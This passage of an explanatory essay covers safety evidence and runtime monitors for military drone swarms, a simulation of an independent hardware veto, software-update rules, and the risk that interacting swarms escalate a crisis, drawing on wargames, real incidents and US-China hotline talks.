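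Something very similar destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket on 4 June 1996. Its engineers had reused navigation software that had flown successfully on Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer. On Ariane 4 the number always fitted, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster, and less than 40 seconds into the flight the number became too large. The backup navigation unit, which had identical hardware and software, failed first, and the active unit failed a fraction of a second later. The rocket's main computer then treated the active unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, and the rocket broke up.

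The calculation that failed served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the engineers had kept it running because Ariane 4 had needed it. According to the official inquiry, a test with Ariane 5's expected trajectory could have revealed the fault, but nobody had run one on the navigation unit. The years of success on Ariane 4 were good evidence only about speeds within Ariane 4's range.

Logs for a mixed fleet should record the software's inputs as well as its hours of use. If the logs show that boats have run the route planner only at speeds below 20 metres per second, those hours are not direct evidence of how it performs at 60. Engineers can then focus drone tests on the speeds the boats have not covered.

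### A simple monitor for complicated software

Nobody can test a large autonomy stack for three million hours on every vehicle, so engineers often protect it with something simpler. This is runtime assurance, in which a small, verified monitor overrides a complex controller when a safety limit is about to be broken. Borghoff and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. Take a boat that travels at 10 metres per second, brakes at 0.5 metres per second squared and therefore needs 100 metres to stop. Once a second, its monitor goes through four steps:

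1. It receives the command that the mission software proposes.
2. It calculates where the boat would be after another second of following that command, and whether the boat could still stop in time.
3. If so, it passes the command on unchanged.
4. If not, it switches to a backup controller that only knows how to brake.

With a pier 115 metres ahead, the boat will be 105 metres away after a second, so the monitor lets it continue. At 105 metres, another second would leave only 95, less than the 100 metres the boat needs to stop, so the monitor brakes and the boat stops five metres from the pier. Engineers can check this arithmetic thoroughly even if the mission software is a neural network that nobody can fully analyse.

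A control barrier function intervenes more gradually. Engineers choose a quantity h that is positive while the vehicle is safe and zero at the limit. If the boat has to stay 50 metres from a fixed obstacle at distance d, then h = d − 50. The controller may let h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The constant α sets how fast the boat may approach the obstacle from a given distance. When the boat heads straight for the obstacle at speed v, h falls by v metres every second, so the rule becomes v ≤ α(d − 50). With α at 0.05 per second, the boat may travel at 10 metres per second when it is 250 metres away, 5 at 150 metres and 1 at 70 metres. If the mission software requests a higher speed than the rule allows, the filter replaces it with the highest permitted speed, so the boat slows smoothly and never crosses the 50-metre line.

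Vehicles can share the method, but each barrier needs its own evidence because the guarantee depends on values specific to one vehicle. With α at 0.2, the boat could keep its full speed until it was 100 metres from the obstacle, but would then have to brake at 2 metres per second squared, four times what it can manage. The mathematics would still look correct, but the boat needs 100 metres to stop, so it would cross the line and stop only at the obstacle. The rule doesn't work for the drone at all, because it permits no forward speed at 50 metres and the drone would stall long before reaching that distance. The drone's barrier has to be based on turning or climbing.

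Limits can also conflict. In a channel 80 metres wide, the boat can't stay 50 metres from both banks, so no command satisfies the filter. The boat may already be violating a limit when it starts. The Navy drone boat that capsized its towboat had a rule to stay 80 metres from every object, even though it was tied to the towboat.

### What Guarded Swarms tested

Most runtime assurance is itself software, so an attacker who takes over a vehicle's computer may be able to switch it off. Guarded Swarms, the Petri-net design described earlier, would put the last check in analogue circuits between the controller and the motors. Some would limit thrust, and others would respond to tilt or nearby obstacles. Borghoff and colleagues also propose a radio tone whose loss makes a vehicle land or shut down. That would stop a runaway drone, but jamming the tone could ground the whole group.

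In 2026 Borghoff and colleagues ran the design for the first time, in a simulation with two quadcopters and a ground vehicle. A small drone approached a 400-metre stretch of coast from the sea. The simulation used the code of a real autopilot, PX4, and a separate program on each vehicle stood in for the analogue board. This program read only the vehicle's own sensors and blocked commands when the vehicle was too close to an obstacle, tilted too far or low on battery.

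The most important experiment concerned who carries out the veto. In the original version, the program that steered the drone was supposed to obey the board. The researchers then added an independent gate between that program and the autopilot, and simulated two attacks:

| Attack | Veto left to the steering program | Veto enforced by a separate gate |
|---|---|---|
| A forged mission sends a drone towards a building | No collisions in 10 runs | No collisions in 10 runs |
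| The attacker controls the steering program | 10 collisions in 10 runs, at almost 5 metres per second | No collisions in 10 runs, and the drone stopped about 6 metres away |

The board gave the same warning either way, but a compromised program could ignore it. A buyer should therefore ask both what a monitor checks and where in the vehicle it takes effect.

The board's clock was another weak point. The board rejects old sensor readings, so when the researchers held the clock at zero, it grounded a healthy drone in all ten runs. When they froze the clock at a plausible time instead, the board failed to detect that the sensors had stopped and kept using their last readings. A separate timer on the board would fix both problems.

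The best evidence on group hazards is an accident during development. Each time the sensors reconfirmed the intruder, the software issued the mission again as if it were new and assigned it to the nearest drone. As the intruder moved, a different drone became the nearest, so the software sent both drones to the same point and they collided. Each drone's board was working, but it detected obstacles only along a single forward beam, and the drones approached each other outside it. The tilt guard reacted after the impact, when holding position could no longer help. Tests of one drone would not have revealed the fault, which the researchers corrected by making the software assign each target only once.

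The simulation also showed how long a human supervisor would have to approve a mission. A confirmed threat remained valid for about 18.5 seconds. Missions started in all 20 runs when approval came after ten seconds, and in none when it came after 20 seconds. That leaves little time to think, and because a script played the supervisor, the trials don't show whether people could make good decisions in that time.

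The samples are small. The researchers calculate that 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16 per cent, and ten runs with up to 28 per cent. All the runs used one scenario. The simulated sensors derived their readings from the intruder's true position, so the results do not show how often real sensors would miss it. The stand-in for the board shared a computer with the software it was supposed to restrain, so the central promise of physical independence remains untested. In a separate test of the board alone, one unsafe command out of 400 got through in one of five runs, probably because of timing on that shared computer.

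A working board would cover only part of the safety case. It can stop a drone from flying into a building, but it cannot detect that the drone is about to attack the wrong building from a safe distance.

Moving the coordination rules into hardware could help with that, since a chip could block the release of any mission that lacks a valid human authorisation. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes this for a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The paper presents a concept, without a prototype or measurements. It also leaves open how the chip would keep its guarantees when vehicles join or leave during a mission, which can happen in any swarm. Like the Petri net, the chip would depend on the labels it receives being correct.

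### What an update does to the evidence

New software can make old evidence irrelevant, so it matters how often the software is updated. Suppose a navy updates 30 boats every two weeks and runs all of them day and night. Between updates they collect 10,080 hours, enough to support a failure rate of about one per 3,400 hours. To support a rate of one per million hours, the navy would need about 8,900 boats. If every update resets the count, testing in use will never support the lowest failure rates.

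The alternative is to show that most of the evidence survives. How much does depends on the change:

| Change | Evidence that probably still holds | Evidence to collect again |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on the operator's map | Vehicle and group tests | Operator trials, if colours carry warnings |
| New ship recogniser | Braking, steering and lost-link tests | Recognition tests, and group tests that depend on its labels |
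| Shorter time limit before a silent vehicle loses its task | Tests of each vehicle alone | Group tests with broken links |
| New engine in the boat | The drone's own tests | The boat's stopping distance, its barrier settings and group tests |

Runtime assurance helps because a monitor that stays the same through 50 updates of the mission software can keep accumulating operating hours. But those hours are useful only if the monitor had to act during them. A new mission layer may also take the boat into situations that were rare in the earlier hours.

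The Pentagon's latest rules favour speed. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), in force since 8 September, tells developers to treat software as never finished and to test it continuously instead of only at the end. Testers are to accept automated results if they are realistic enough, and officials are to accept shared evidence instead of repeating assessments. Developers must validate software safety and a means of returning to an earlier version, but the instruction's procedures don't require a safety case. The procedures also don't apply to software funded as research or prototyping until it moves into acquisition or operational use, so they may not cover an experimental swarm for some time.

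Continuous testing could strengthen a safety case. If a boat reports every near miss, engineers get evidence against the case within hours, and automated tests can check each new version against every accident so far. Sharing evidence between vehicles is riskier. The instruction's examples of evidence are lists of software components, records of how a program was built, security scans and data on how it runs. A scan for known vulnerabilities produces the same result for the same code on a boat or a drone, but stopping distance depends on the vehicle. An official who accepts a shared package therefore still has to check whether it contains any evidence about the vehicle in question.

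The instruction has stricter rules for code written by AI. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security, and developers remain accountable for the result. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, reads this as a hint that staff could be held responsible if something goes wrong. The review rule depends on knowing which functions are critical. For example, a shorter time limit in the task auction can send two boats into the same water. Without an analysis of the whole group, a programmer might see only a small gain in efficiency and not mark the change for review.

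The UK Ministry of Defence also allows for fast development, but warns that it requires more emphasis on managing change. Contractors have to update the hazard analysis as necessary for every change, keep the safety case valid and record the exact version on each vehicle. The version records matter during a gradual rollout, because if half of the 30 boats have the new version, the navy is running a mixed group that may not have been covered in either the old tests or the new ones. The navy should test that combination before the first boat gets the update.

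## Whether swarms make escalation more likely

A navy can test its new software with its old software before any boat leaves port, but not with a rival navy's, so the two navies' software may first interact in a crisis. Critics of military autonomy fear that such an interaction could start a war neither government wanted. Others expect uncrewed vehicles to make crises safer, because governments rarely go to war over a lost machine. Some evidence supports each view, but very little of it comes from swarms.

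### Kinds of escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. It is deliberate if a government chooses it, for example by bombing a port to force an enemy to negotiate. *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), written by the retired submarine commander Tom Shugart for CNAS, a Washington think tank, distinguishes two unintended kinds. Accidental escalation starts with an unplanned incident. Shugart's example is the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, where American forces reported a torpedo-boat attack that appears never to have happened, and the United States went to war with North Vietnam. Inadvertent escalation starts with a planned action whose effect the planners did not foresee. When Germany marched through Belgium in 1914, it did not expect Britain to declare war.

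Escalation is accidental if it follows from a drone boat firing because of a faulty sensor. It is inadvertent if the boat fires as its rules require and the enemy mistakes this for the start of an offensive. Testing could catch the faulty sensor, but a boat that followed its rules as written would pass the test.

Crisis instability means that each side in a confrontation has a reason to strike first, because it could lose its forces by waiting. An arms race is a slower process in which each side buys more weapons because the other does. Swarms could speed up an arms race and still make crises more stable. If a surprise attack sinks two ships, a navy with five loses 40 per cent of its fleet, while a navy with 100 boats that loses two is down 2 per cent, so its enemy gains less by striking first. This matters at sea because, as Shugart points out, a surprise missile salvo can make the smaller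 navy the larger one within minutes. But the advantage disappears if all 100 boats depend on one command ship.

### Machines react faster than leaders can intervene

The argument about speed goes as follows:

1. Software in a swarm can respond to a threat within seconds.
2. Leaders need minutes or hours to learn what has happened and decide what to do.
3. One swarm's response can trigger a response from the other.
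4. A clash can therefore grow through many rounds before any leader has made a decision.

The usual reply is that speed does little harm unless the software is allowed to take serious steps by itself. If boats can turn and spread out in seconds but need a person's approval to jam or fire, a hundred fast moves may crowd a strait without causing casualties. Fast defences can also give leaders more time, because a captain whose ship can stop incoming drones automatically has less need to ask for an immediate strike on their launch site.

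The historical record is also somewhat reassuring. *Wars are not accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have broken out without policymakers' authorisation. But that record comes from forces in which people carried out almost every step and could hesitate or refuse, so it is weaker evidence about swarms. It also doesn't rule out deadly clashes short of war.

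### Cheap losses lower the threshold for force

When an uncrewed aircraft is lost, no crew is killed or captured, so leaders may approve missions that they would refuse for a crewed aircraft. Rival forces then encounter each other more often, and each encounter is another chance for fighting to spread. *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, describes this as a moral hazard.

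Lin-Greenberg also makes the main counterargument, that governments retaliate less when they lose only a machine. He expects more frequent but generally less intense conflicts. Whether that makes a wider war more likely depends on how many confrontations occur and how likely each is to escalate. Suppose rivals have ten confrontations a year between crewed aircraft, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of leading to wider fighting. The chance of wider fighting that year is 65 per cent. If drones raise the number of confrontations to 40 but cut the risk of each to 2 per cent, the chance falls to 55 per cent. With 100 confrontations at 2 per cent each, it rises to 87 per cent. Nobody has measured the number of confrontations or the risk of each for swarms.

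### Intent is hard to read

Defenders judge an approaching group by its size, course and signals. If scouts, decoys and armed drones look alike, a patrol and an attack may look alike as well. And if waiting could cost the defenders their ship, they have a reason to assume the worst. They should fire, on a simple calculation, when

p × L > (1 − p) × M

where p is the probability that the group is attacking, L is the harm from waiting if it is, and M is the harm from firing if it isn't. With p at 5 per cent, firing makes sense only if L is more than 19 times M. Decoys keep defenders from learning enough to change p. A group without crews also has a lower M, so defenders will fire at it sooner than at crewed aircraft.

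One counterargument is that a lower M also makes the mistake less serious, and that doubt can hold people back. On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and NATO aircraft shot down several of them. Many of the wrecks were Gerbera decoys. Poland called the incursion deliberate, Russia denied having targeted Poland, and President Trump said it could have been a mistake. Poland asked its allies for consultations, and NATO sent more forces to its eastern flank, but nobody struck Russia. But no one has shown that the drones were a swarm, and the allies had days to decide how to respond.

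### Nuclear forces may look vulnerable

The most serious argument concerns nuclear weapons:

1. Deterrence requires that enough nuclear weapons survive a first strike to retaliate.
2. Submarines and mobile launchers survive mainly because the enemy doesn't know where they are.
3. Large numbers of cheap sensors could find them, and cheap weapons could damage them or the radars and radios they rely on.
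4. A government that fears this may put its weapons on higher alert or plan to launch them earlier, which makes a mistaken launch more likely.

The American research organisation RAND (2018) warned that the nuclear balance depends on conditions that may not hold as computing and data improve. According to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018), the experts RAND convened thought more sensors and faster analysis could convince states that their nuclear forces were increasingly vulnerable.

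A disarming strike would be very difficult even with swarms. An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of finding and destroying each of 20 mobile launchers has only a 12 per cent chance of destroying all of them, if the outcomes are independent. Finding submarines in the open ocean is harder still. An underwater drone that can detect a submarine within five kilometres covers about 79 square kilometres, so watching a patrol area of a million square kilometres would take almost 13,000 drones. But three could watch a strait 30 kilometres wide, so the danger is greater where submarines have to pass through narrow waters to reach the ocean.

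The other problem with this reply is that a government can fear an attack that is unlikely to succeed. It might raise its alert level over a 12 per cent chance of losing every launcher.

The closest real case is Ukraine's attack of 1 June 2025, in which 117 small drones left trucks parked near Russian air bases and struck bombers, some of which can carry nuclear weapons. By Ukraine's account, each drone had its own pilot, so this wasn't a swarm. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that about 20 were hit and half of those destroyed. The attack showed that many cheap drones can reach part of a nuclear force. Russia did not use nuclear weapons in response, but the two countries were already at war, and the attack left Russia's submarines and land-based missiles untouched.

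### Two patrols at a disputed line

Suppose two navies patrol a disputed line at sea. Each has ten drone boats in the area and has sent two to the line. The eastern swarm has a rule to keep one more boat there than the other side, and the western swarm has a rule to match the other side's number. Both rules are reasonable precautions, and against an opponent that doesn't react, either would immediately lead to a stable number of boats. Each swarm takes 20 seconds to count the boats and respond.

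1. After 20 seconds, the eastern swarm has counted two western boats and sends up a third of its own.
2. After 40 seconds, the western swarm sends up a third boat to match.
3. The eastern swarm sends a fourth, the western swarm matches it, and this continues until all 20 boats are at the line, after 5 minutes and 20 seconds.
4. In the crowd, an eastern boat swerves to avoid another and comes within 300 metres of a western one. The western boat follows its self-defence rule and points a targeting radar at it.
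5. Twenty seconds later, the eastern swarm follows its own rule and jams the radar.
6. The western swarm's rules treat jamming at close range as the start of an attack. It opens fire 6 minutes and 20 seconds after the encounter began.

An officer who noticed the third boat at once but needed ten minutes to get a decision from the capital would be too late. No boat malfunctioned and every move was defensive, so the escalation was inadvertent.

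The build-up follows from two numbers:

eastern boats = western boats at the last count + a  
western boats = eastern boats at the last count + b

Each full round adds a + b boats to each side, where a and b are the margins the two swarms are told to keep over each other. Here a is 1 and b is 0, so the numbers grow until the reserves run out. If the western navy had told its swarm to keep one boat fewer than the other side, b would be −1 and the build-up would stop after the first move. Two swarms told to match each other exactly seem safe because a + b is zero, but if one of them mistakes a decoy for a real boat, it behaves as if its margin were 1.

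Either navy could also stop the build-up on its own by capping the number of boats it sends to the line. If the western swarm never sends more than four, the eastern one stops at five. The cap would weaken protection against a real attack, because reserves two nautical miles back would need three minutes to reach the line at 40 knots.

If each swarm waited five minutes before every move, the same 16 moves would take 80 minutes, which helps only if somebody notices and orders a halt. Requiring a person's approval before jamming or firing would stop the sequence after the radar came on, though the boats would still be crowded together. The requirement needs to cover jamming because jamming can cut off the other side's operator, who might otherwise call the boats back.

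### The flash crash as a comparison

Writers on this subject often compare such encounters to the American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. That afternoon a fund company's program began to sell about $4.1 billion of stock-index futures at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. Fast automated traders passed the contracts among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes. Then the exchange automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds, prices steadied, and the market recovered most of its loss the same afternoon. This is US regulators' account, though later researchers have disputed how much the program mattered.

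The crash shows that sensible rules can combine to produce a result nobody intended, and that a very short pause can be enough to stop it. But the pause worked because the exchange could stop everyone at once. Nobody can do that to two navies, and a swarm that pauses alone may lose its boats while it waits. Falling prices also attract buyers, which tends to end a crash, whereas a growing number of armed boats has no similar calming effect on the other side. Sinkings also can't be reversed, whereas the exchanges later cancelled thousands of the most extreme trades.

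### What wargames have found

RAND's 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* includes a wargame about a conflict with widespread autonomous weapons. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also switched their systems between levels of autonomy to signal resolve. Such signals are risky because, as CNAS notes, outsiders can't readily verify whether a vehicle is under remote control or acting by itself. An enemy could miss a signal or see one where there is none.

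RAND's researchers also concluded that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals to de-escalate. They called the study exploratory. A single game can show that a path to war is plausible, but to tell how much the machines contributed, researchers would need a matching game in which people made all the decisions.

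*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) compared responses to the loss of crewed and uncrewed aircraft in otherwise identical games. Lin-Greenberg divided 28 people with US military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over a neighbouring US ally. In three games the aircraft was an MC-12 and its crew of four died. In the other four it was a remotely piloted Predator.

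| Aircraft lost | Teams | Teams that recommended military strikes |
|---|---|---|
| MC-12 with four people aboard | 3 | 3 |
| Predator drone | 4 | 0 |

If the type of aircraft had made no difference, the chance that the three teams recommending strikes would be exactly the three that had lost a crew is 1 in 35. The teams' discussions also suggest that the type of aircraft mattered. Players joked about the lost drone, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." They still worried about looking weak, and proposed protests, sanctions and shows of force. One team wanted fighter jets to escort future drones, which would put people back in danger.

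Lin-Greenberg then surveyed 158 US officers about a similar incident. They chose from five responses, from doing nothing to an air strike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued. Both samples were American and military, and no opposing team reacted to the players' plans. Lin-Greenberg also mentions another wargame in which players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drones, which fits the argument about more frequent incidents.

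CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found that the level of a rival's AI had no observable effect on players' strategy in a set of randomised crisis games in 2023. This is some evidence that AI doesn't change everything about a crisis. But people chose the strategy in those games, so the result doesn't address software that reacts before people can.

### The Global Hawk and other real cases

On 20 June 2019 Iran shot down an RQ-4 Global Hawk, a US Navy surveillance drone worth about $130 million. The United States responded with a cyberattack. The World's *Ladder theory part I* (2022) argues that the incident did not lead to war because the aircraft was a drone. President Trump's comments support this. Lin-Greenberg quotes him as saying "We had nobody in the drone" and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference".

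The case came closer to escalation than that suggests. Trump said he called off air strikes ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that they might kill 150 people, which he considered disproportionate to the loss of a drone. The drone's lack of a crew therefore mattered, and so did the hours he had to ask about casualties and change his mind.

Lin-Greenberg gives a second comparison from 2015. In October Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had entered its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the shootdown. The next month Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Besides having a crew, the jet was worth far more than the small drone.

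This evidence suggests that people who lose one unarmed or remotely piloted drone usually hold back, but it is weaker evidence about swarms. Losing forty vehicles in an afternoon could seriously weaken a force, and Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to provoke stronger responses. The people he observed holding back also had half an hour to argue, while the boats at the disputed line took 20 seconds per move. A swarm may carry weapons and operate beside crewed ships, so firing at it could kill someone. If a shared software fault silenced thirty boats at once, their owner might take it for an attack.

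No public wargame or field trial appears to have put two swarms with independently written rules against each other in a crisis. The incidents of 2026 involved other kinds of software. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) refers to a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between the United States and China that spring. In that case people received bad information, which is a separate danger from software acting without them.

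### Swarms that block other swarms

Defensive swarms could give leaders the alternative to retaliation that they need. In an announcement dated 9 September, Lockheed Martin (2026) described a demonstration of one, called CARI, at a US Army event. A radar detected a group of drones playing the enemy, and the software released defending drones from a launcher on a truck. These flew into the attackers' path and formed a three-dimensional "wall", which changed shape as the attackers moved or split up. The company said the wall remained effective after two drones temporarily lost their connection. An operator could then switch the defenders to a mode in which they lock onto individual attackers.

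This is a company's account of its own product. The company doesn't state how many drones took part or how many attackers got past the wall. It reports that the defenders achieved a lock, which established "the ability for active intercepts", but doesn't claim that any of them hit an attacker.

The best feature for limiting escalation is that an operator must switch the drones to interception. Before that, they can get in the way, which gives people time to find out what is approaching. This kind of defence also stops an attack without striking the country it came from.

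The automatic launch is more worrying because, if the radar software labels a harmless group as hostile, the other side will see a swarm take off towards its aircraft. It may have no way to tell that these drones are defensive, and Lockheed Martin advertises both offensive and defensive uses for the software family that CARI belongs to. Two walls that each change shape in response to the other would also resemble the two patrols at the line. Over a longer period, rivals could respond to a good defence by building larger attacking swarms, or its owner could be tempted to strike first, believing it could stop the retaliation.

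### Limits, signals and rules at sea

Confidence-building measures are voluntary steps that make rivals' forces more predictable. CNAS recommends several for uncrewed vehicles and argues that they should concern things the other side can check. Outsiders can observe a boat's position, speed, lights and broadcasts, and sometimes whether it is armed, but they can't readily check when its software would open fire.

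Geographic limits pass this test. A zone closed to armed uncrewed boats would have prevented the crowd at the disputed line, and a single boat inside it would be a clear violation. Agreeing on where to put the zone would be difficult, because China claims much of the South China Sea and the United States is unlikely to accept a boundary that seems to recognise that claim. A boat with a false satellite position could also cross the boundary without its owner knowing.

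Identification signals would be easier to agree on. Standard lights or radio messages could mark a vehicle as uncrewed, and CNAS proposes a way to indicate loss of control. If the eastern boat had been able to signal that it was only avoiding a collision, the western boat might have left its targeting radar off. But navies also want their swarms to deceive opponents, and a false loss-of-control signal would make later ones harder to believe.

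The existing rules for encounters at sea cover uncrewed vessels badly. The international collision regulations define a vessel as any kind of watercraft, according to Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, so they include drone boats. But existing agreements either require precautions that assume a crew, such as a permanent lookout, or explicitly cover only crewed craft, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024). In 2023 a Russian fighter harassed and collided with an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. The fighter's behaviour would have broken the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea if the drone had been crewed, according to an article in War on the Rocks.

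That agreement is the best precedent. It made collisions between the two navies less frequent and less severe, according to CNAS, but Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s. Better wording would probably not have protected the MQ-9 either, since the Russian pilots were harassing it on purpose. Such rules help governments that want to avoid a clash, but they can do harm in a crisis if one side treats a violation as a reason to escalate.

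Shugart tested several options in a tabletop exercise with the Hoover Institution, set in a future South China Sea crisis in which both powers had large uncrewed fleets. The experts concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules even if China refused or cheated. Shugart reasons that American vehicles would probably follow such rules anyway, and that predictable behaviour by even one side reduces accidents. The cap at the disputed line works the same way. But CNAS cautions that governments may set the rules aside in a full crisis, because they will want to use uncrewed vehicles as a milder step than sending people.

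CNAS also recommends banning nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles, which would remove one of the worst possible misunderstandings. Such a ban would be hard to verify, but both governments have their own reasons to keep nuclear weapons under close control.

### Hotlines and the talks with China

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and Washington used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. Links with China have been less dependable, and China suspended one set of talks when tension made them most useful. Washington and Beijing agreed on a defence telephone link in February 2008 after years of negotiation, according to another article in War on the Rocks. UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027* reports that talks under a 1998 agreement on maritime safety stopped in August 2022, after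 Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and resumed only in April 2024.

After the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the American side announced a dialogue with China on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two governments were establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* explained that the governments still had to agree on which incidents would require a report. Most of the examples that experts gave VOA involved cyberspace, such as an AI agent that breaks into websites or shuts down a hospital.

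It is therefore unclear whether the channel would cover a drone swarm. A proposal discussed before the summit would have covered one, because it included notice of any act by an autonomous system that the other side could mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has suggested a separate military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

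The military talks are closer to the problem. A working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers later met in Shanghai to review the rules for air and sea encounters, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet. The report doesn't mention uncrewed vessels. Adding them to the existing rules would be a modest step, and the two sides have already agreed on topics for their working group in 2027.

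A hotline can help even between hostile neighbours. During the Russian incursion of September 2025, Belarus, a close Russian ally, warned Poland that drones were approaching, according to Poland's chief of staff. Poland had time to use the warning, but the boats at the disputed line would open fire after 6 minutes and 20 seconds, and two governments could easily need longer to find the right officers and an interpreter. A call could still stop the fighting from spreading if each side believed that the other's boats had followed a rule rather than an order. To prevent the first shot, the boats would need a limit in their software before they left port.
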